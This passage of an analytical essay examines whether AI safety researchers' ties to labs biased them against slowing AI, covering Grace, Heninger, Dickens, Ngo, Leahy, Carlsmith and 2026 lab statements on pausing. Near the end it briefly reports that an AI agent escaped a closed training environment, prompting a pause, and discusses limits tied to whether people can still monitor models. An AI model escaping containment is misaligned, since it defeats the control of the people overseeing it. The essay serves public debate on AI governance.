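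The reply most relevant to Grace's suggestion defended the motives themselves. A commenter thought that much of what she had called silly looked like rules of thumb learned from hard experience. In the commenter's view, the obvious answer to certain famous questions is horribly wrong, and people have learned not to act on it because group after group did so and became awful. Reluctance to side with the Luddites or to obstruct other people's work could come from such rules.

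A reader who had seen a draft of the essay made a similar point in a later review. The reader argued that because technological progress had been the main driver of human success, there should be a "huge prior", or strong presumption, against stopping almost any technology. They had come to agree with most of Grace's arguments, but still thought their early hesitation reflected something important. They had since seen people around them come to support slowing AI on grounds that felt more rhetorical than reasoned.

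If that is right, discomfort with Luddism reflects a long record of people trying to stop things that turned out well, which is evidence. But the presumption concerns technologies in general, and Grace was writing for people who already believed that AI might kill everybody. The presumption gave them a reason to demand a good argument before slowing AI, but it did not excuse them from listening to one.

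### A shared hope

Jeffrey Heninger, whom Grace thanks at the end of her essay, proposed shared belief as a cause, rather than a mistake or a private interest. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* starts from Alexander's comparison of AI safety with environmentalism. Alexander had argued that safety and capabilities researchers are close mostly for strategic reasons. Heninger thinks they are close because both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align.

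Outsiders can reject every part of this. They may doubt that humanity should have long-term goals, or that those goals should be utopian. They may think that the main obstacles are social and that better machines won't remove them. Heninger accepts long-term goals and, with caution, utopian ones, but he does not think AGI is the best way to achieve them.

Heninger sorts environmentalists by their views on energy. Some want people to use much less of it, while others want plenty from wind, sunlight or nuclear power. A smaller group accepts that fossil fuels are here to stay and tries to clean them up, by scrubbing sulfur from coal smoke or building pipelines that spill less. He thinks AI safety researchers are like this last group, and he would not be surprised if one of its members went to parties with oil executives or founded a fracking company. He would like to see more of the AI equivalent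 of solar power advocates, people who want a magnificent future and refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable, and he asks how much compute colonizing the stars would need.

A shared ideology differs from self-interest in what would change a person's mind. Someone who defends AI for a salary has less reason to after leaving the job. Someone who believes in it keeps defending it without pay, but might stop if convinced that ordinary medical research would cure aging just as well. If Heninger is right, safety researchers with no ties to the labs should be about as dismissive of slowing AI as those with many, whereas the stronger charge implies that the ties make a difference.

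Heninger's account doesn't explain why people would refuse to delay AGI. Belief in a glorious future explains why they would refuse to give it up, but anyone who expects that future to last for millions of years should gladly wait a decade for better odds of reaching it.

The wish to be there in person could fill the gap, and it is self-interested and already on Grace's list. Another possibility is that people hear "slower" as "never". Some people had objected to Grace by asking whether humanity should just never build powerful AI and die when the sun swallows the Earth. Some seemed to fear that AI research, once halted, would never restart. She found this so wild that she suspected she was missing part of the reasoning.

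Some believers also had an argument for speed. In a 2015 passage that Grace quotes in a footnote, Nick Beckstead reasoned that advanced AI could help overcome other threats to humanity, so if it came sooner and the world survived it, people would spend less time exposed to those threats. On his "simple interpretation" of some survey results, speeding up AI could easily reduce the overall danger from the most extreme catastrophes. Grace had not heard this view recently, but Beckstead had worked through it seven years before her essay and reached the opposite conclusion to hers.

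### Arguing about bias

Andrew Critch runs the company Encultured AI and works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to his forum profile. He had been saying for years that ordinary people easily understand why machines smarter than humans might be dangerous. Commenting on Grace's essay, Critch wrote that it had felt "fraught to even suggest" on LessWrong that outsiders might recognize the danger and therefore be worth coordinating with.

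One commenter called Grace's suggestion a hyperbolic and unfair accusation. The commenter argued that the whole field of AI governance rests on the idea of slowing AI, and that nobody finds the idea controversial. There are usually "all sorts of sinister biases" on every side of a dispute, the commenter added, and people should argue the substance instead of trading accusations. Another commenter, who spent time among safety researchers in Berkeley, said that governance was well respected there.

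Critch's main example was one of his own posts. Someone had replied with the objection about gain-of-function research, and readers had rated that reply very highly. Several people in the new discussion said that it was a good question and that they were still waiting for an answer. A highly rated but unwelcome question can make a subject feel forbidden to the person being asked. But the high rating is better evidence that readers disagreed with Critch than that they refused to think.

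Arguing the substance is the right way to find out whether slowing AI is wise, for the reasons C. S. Lewis gave, but it can't settle why so few people had been arguing the substance before. If a bias keeps a topic off the agenda, a rule that everyone must stick to the merits of what is on the agenda won't add it. The rule makes more sense once people are discussing the topic, as they plainly were by then.

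Another commenter was willing to discuss motives. In 2020 they had argued that nobody should build a technology that threatens human existence until it is proven safe, and had found little support among rationalists and effective altruists. They told Grace they had concluded, "as you did", that this mostly reflected people's "subjective techno-futurist desires", though Grace had been much less sure. Their comment is a second report of the same indifference, which they had met two years earlier, but someone whose proposal has failed also has a motive for blaming the audience.

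Grace said little about motives in 2023. She told Hear This Idea that people jumped very quickly to the story that they were in a race. She also noticed that people who said nothing as valuable as AI could be held back often complained that American drug regulators held back valuable medicines over tiny concerns. She suggested that intellectuals close to the field might doubt the risk altogether because their social identity was tied to the answer. She contrasted them with a woman showing her makeup in a Sephora shop, who had no such stake and was pretty concerned about the risk.

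Commenters in the original discussions were more suspicious of the people building AI. One asked why influential staff at the labs were so keen to race, and suggested status, money, power and a seat at the table, but then objected that all of these explanations were oddly dismissive of how such capable people reason. Ramiro, writing under Grace's essay, was tempted to think that developers who voice fears about safety and then release products anyway are either insincere or "willingly courting doom". Insincere talk of safety might help them attract talented staff without paying higher salaries. But someone had already given the first commenter an answer that also fits Ramiro's developers: they may think the risk is fairly low, expect someone worse to build the technology if they don't, and fear a permanent dictatorship more than AI itself.

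## The stronger charge: jobs, money and the record since 2023

Michael Dickens explained in a forum post why he found it hard to trust that people in AI safety really care about safety. Many of them work at AI companies or used to, he wrote, and stand to make money if AI advances faster. He thought the same was true of the grantmakers who fund safety projects. After a brief look at a few, he saw financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund.

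Dickens also described a conflict of interest that doesn't involve money. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that machine learning research is what safety needs. A pause might end that research. He asked whether any who oppose a pause do so for ethical reasons or because it would interfere with their careers.

The ties are easy to find. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the labs' models, came from the labs. It would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, coworkers or lovers at a lab or in their own office. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient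 Giving is its main funder, and reports that people in the field generally seem to handle these tensions in good faith.

Dickens had much less evidence that the ties had changed anyone's mind. He guessed that for every organization that is open about its motives, at least three only pretend to care about human extinction, but he had not counted. He also warned that he might be too pessimistic about some strategies, because he thought the AI companies' current plans had a two in three chance of ending in catastrophe.

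His example of openness was the director of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The director had written that he "selfishly" cared about AI arriving soon enough to benefit him, his family and his friends, and that ten years could make a big difference to his older relatives. He also put the chance that AI turns out bad for humanity at 15%. The director was endorsing the first motive on Grace's list, which a person could hold without having met anyone from a lab.

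A safety researcher at DeepMind replied to Dickens that reducing extinction risk was a fairly large part of their own motivation. They would be "completely shocked" if even half of the lab safety people they had in mind were not highly motivated by it, since anyone who just wanted to do enjoyable machine learning could do it in plenty of other places. They accepted that the conflicts of interest seemed real, and thought it more reasonable to be skeptical of senior leaders. This is a good answer to the claim that safety researchers don't care, but people who care a great deal about preventing a catastrophe can still be too quick to reject a remedy that would put them out of work.

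### Alignment research that built chatbots

Richard Ngo, a former insider who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, makes a more detailed version of the charge. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push toward artificial general intelligence in the name of safety. He calls their approach "pragmatic alignment". He says they justified projects by predicting consequences and almost never called out colleagues who misused such arguments. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can usually find one in which their preferred project helps.

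His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed the technique as a first step toward supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It made language models much more useful. Other researchers there worked on WebGPT, a model that browsed the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into the field. A safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind started DeepMind's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

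Ngo is especially critical of arguments about overhangs. Shah had used the idea to argue against slowing down, but people at the labs used it to argue for speeding up. They reasoned that progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. This works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress in the meantime. Ngo complains that everyone assumed the limit was some input other than the one they were working on. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The plan did contradict the argument, though Altman could have changed his mind.

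The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, replied to Ngo at length. He agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad in retrospect. He said he was following much the same policy as the researchers Ngo criticized, and should change course if it had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that it had. He thought today's models could have been much more inclined to cause havoc, or could have reasoned in a form that nobody can read. He also thought useful alignment work was bound to make AI more commercially valuable, so the fact that it had done so didn't show much about whether the policy had made things worse.

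Ngo answered that weighing the good against the harm would mean comparing the real world with alternatives that nobody can reliably assess. He was more confident of a narrower claim, that people had been rationalizing. Much of his evidence is that researchers at all three companies kept finding safety reasons to build more capable models, but they would have done the same if they had sincerely believed a theory that turned out to be wrong.

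The Anthropic researcher offered a test of his own motives. If he would be happy for every developer to have his results, he was probably not doing the work just to put Anthropic ahead. He admitted that he published less than he used to, in part because some of his work made models more valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who wanted to win the commercial race.

### Before, during and after the job

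Ngo's views changed after he left OpenAI. In 2023, while he still worked there, he warned in a forum debate that campaigning for a pause could make AI safety more like the environmental movement. The field would reach more people, but it would alienate the most competent researchers and obstruct valuable alignment work, much as some environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. He preferred a future in which the best young researchers came to safety people because safety people understood the models best. He still thought public advocacy for strong regulation could be valuable, and he asked campaigners to look for ways to reduce the damage.

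One reader answered that the story would work just as well with the values reversed. In that version, the technical community might make slow progress while drawing talent into the race, and the activists might win laws and treaties. Another reader suggested that Ngo highlight his conflict of interest, and within an hour his post opened with a note that he worked at OpenAI. This second reader had once worked at Google, and remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting there, then slowly growing more cynical after leaving, until their view was roughly what it had been before.

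Unlike most of the evidence, that anecdote follows one person before, during and after a job. The person's opinion of advertising rose on joining Google and fell on leaving, which we wouldn't expect if people joined only because they already liked advertising. But the anecdote is one person's memory, and it is about advertising, not AI.

By 2026 Ngo was more excited about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community, though he doubted that the movement thought clearly enough about politics. He found that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post on the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and he thought it was because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. Prestige and closeness to power had been a large part of why he joined. He was admitting to something very like the stronger charge, but he was looking back after falling out with his old side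 and learning a good deal, including about the chip factories. He is still not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

A researcher at ACS, a group in Prague, pointed out in the same discussion that people get almost no credit for what they decline to do. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable and wrote nothing about them. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since improved. He contrasted this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who became known for his integrity by leaving OpenAI and warning the public. Had Kokotajlo been more farsighted and never joined, he would have struggled to get noticed. If so, the best-known commentators on AI risk will disproportionately be people who were once willing to work at a lab, even if working there changes nobody's opinion.

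### Keeping quiet

In 2023, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe made a different accusation. They had talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress toward artificial general intelligence. Too many, they wrote, said a halt would be great but was infeasible, so they advocated milder measures and hid their real view to avoid seeming extreme. Leahy and Gabe called this lying to gain personal influence, and complained that it made those who did call for a halt look like a fringe.

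This charge is about candor, and it fits poorly with the stronger charge that jobs have changed what people believe. If Leahy and Gabe are right, many people at the labs and around them already want a halt, and their jobs have affected what they say more than what they want. An anonymous poll would then show much more support for stopping than their public statements do. If jobs had changed their beliefs, anonymity would make less difference. The two charges can overlap, though, because people who want a halt may also believe it is infeasible, which is a convenient belief for somebody who would rather not campaign for one.

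One commenter objected that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can openly push for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another commenter doubted that most people at the labs privately believed what Leahy and Gabe wanted them to announce, and worried that such a standard would lead to "accusations that genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty". Leahy and Gabe had heard some of these people say it, but gave no numbers.

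There is some evidence that lab employees can't speak freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people would take on. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. So when few people at a lab publicly call for a slowdown, that is weak evidence of how many want one.

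### Good intentions

An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities objected when someone described people at the labs as evil. The employee wrote that most of them fall somewhere between deeply principled people and people of "unremarkable moral character" who tell themselves a vague story about doing good. A company can do great harm without its staff intending any. The employee believed their own work reduced the danger overall, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%.

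Others replied that people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend, as when someone works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam. The employee accepted that negligence or willful ignorance could be a fair accusation. The objection does defeat any argument that infers what OpenAI's engineers want directly from what the company has done. But it doesn't answer a charge of motivated reasoning, which requires no bad intent. Telling oneself a vague story about doing good is close to motivated reasoning.

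Joe Carlsmith doesn't fit the expectation that lab employees will dismiss slowing AI. At the start of his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he discloses that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself, though the disclosure doesn't mention pay or shares. He writes that some opponents of restraint are in effect saying that if humanity needs to slow down to survive, "our plan is to die". He wants the law to forbid companies from taking dangerous steps until a neutral third party has certified that they meet clear safety standards, which he says is vastly more than they have to do now.

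He also rejects the idea that a race must continue once it has begun. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligence and 60% if its rival gets there first, but only 10% if neither rushes. Each country has reason to rush if it expects its rival to. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. Carlsmith credits Grace's essay for much of this reasoning.

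He lists many ways a pause could do harm. International restraint could concentrate power in whichever body or country enforces it. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. A delay would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. And limits on chips would gradually stop working. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. He still thinks a pause of at least a few years might be achievable, and that many people dismiss the idea too quickly.

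Some of Carlsmith's views suit Anthropic, his employer. He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work altogether, and he is wary of unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian governments. But readers can check the arithmetic about chips regardless of who employs him, and he defends regulation that would be expensive for the company.

### After 2022

The dismissal of slowing AI didn't last, though the jobs and money did, which suggests that they weren't the main reason for it. The LessWrong reviewer who had defended a strong presumption in favor of technology also recalled a "pretty large shift" around when Grace's essay appeared, with slowing AI becoming a much more common goal for the reviewer and many others. The reviewer guessed that the essay had been very influential, but said this was hard to tell. ChatGPT had come out three weeks before the essay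 and may have contributed as much to the shift.

Either way, many people changed their minds while the labs were growing richer, which is evidence against the idea that self-interest had fixed the community's opinion. That evidence is weaker if most of those people had no ties to the labs, and the review doesn't cover whether they did.

In 2026 the labs also began to speak in favor of slowing AI. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers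 included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a lab should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

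These statements refute the simplest form of the stronger charge, that people with a fortune at stake in AI will dismiss slowing it. But they all call for a slowdown that also binds competitors, which could be good for business. Suppose two labs split a $30 billion-a-year market equally, and each spends $10 billion a year on racing the other. Each makes $5 billion. If both cut their spending to $4 billion and still split the market equally, each makes $11 billion. If only one cuts back and its share falls to a fifth, it makes $2 billion and its rival makes $14 billion. Labs that cared only about profit would refuse to slow down alone but would gladly slow down together if somebody enforced the deal.

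Competition law may prevent such a deal. One commenter on Dickens's post said that slowing down could be considered an antitrust violation, and gave a 1 to 2% chance that Anthropic could have coordinated with its main rivals if it had really tried.

The numbers in the example are invented, and a real slowdown might hurt the labs badly, since their investors are paying for growth. A lab that is behind would also lose its chance to catch up. An agreement can be both profitable and necessary for survival. Still, the example shows that support for a joint slowdown reveals little about a lab's motive, because either greed or fear could lead a lab to support it.

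A lab that slows down alone gives better evidence, because the lab itself bears any loss from the delay. OpenAI says it did this in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is OpenAI's own account, and a company whose agent has just escaped has other reasons to stop for a while. Still, on its face, the pause is not what we would expect if the stronger charge were true.

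On the other side, a letter from the Office of Senator Sanders accuses the labs of betraying their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI made similar promises about critical levels of risk. Whether a lab has broken such a promise depends partly on who decides that the risk has become critical, and the labs have mostly decided that themselves.

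OpenAI's proposal would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and set the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Unless someone outside the labs makes that judgment, the labs will again be deciding for themselves.

None of this shows what ordinary lab employees think. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. That is nearly a quarter of the employees who could have signed if there were 5,000 of them, but about 2% if there were 50,000. The signers were also self-selected, and they endorsed having the means to slow down, which is easier to support than slowing down.

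Dickens and Ngo draw on people they know, history and their own memories, and neither cites a survey that compares lab staff with former staff and outsiders. Their evidence can't show whether lab staff dismiss slowing because it would hurt them or because people who already dismissed it are more likely to join and stay. A useful survey would be anonymous and follow the same people as they join and leave the labs. It would also include separate questions about a slowdown that binds every lab and one that binds only the respondent's own. If money drives their views, employees with valuable shares should support a slowdown of every lab about as much as anyone else does, but be much less supportive of one that binds only their own.
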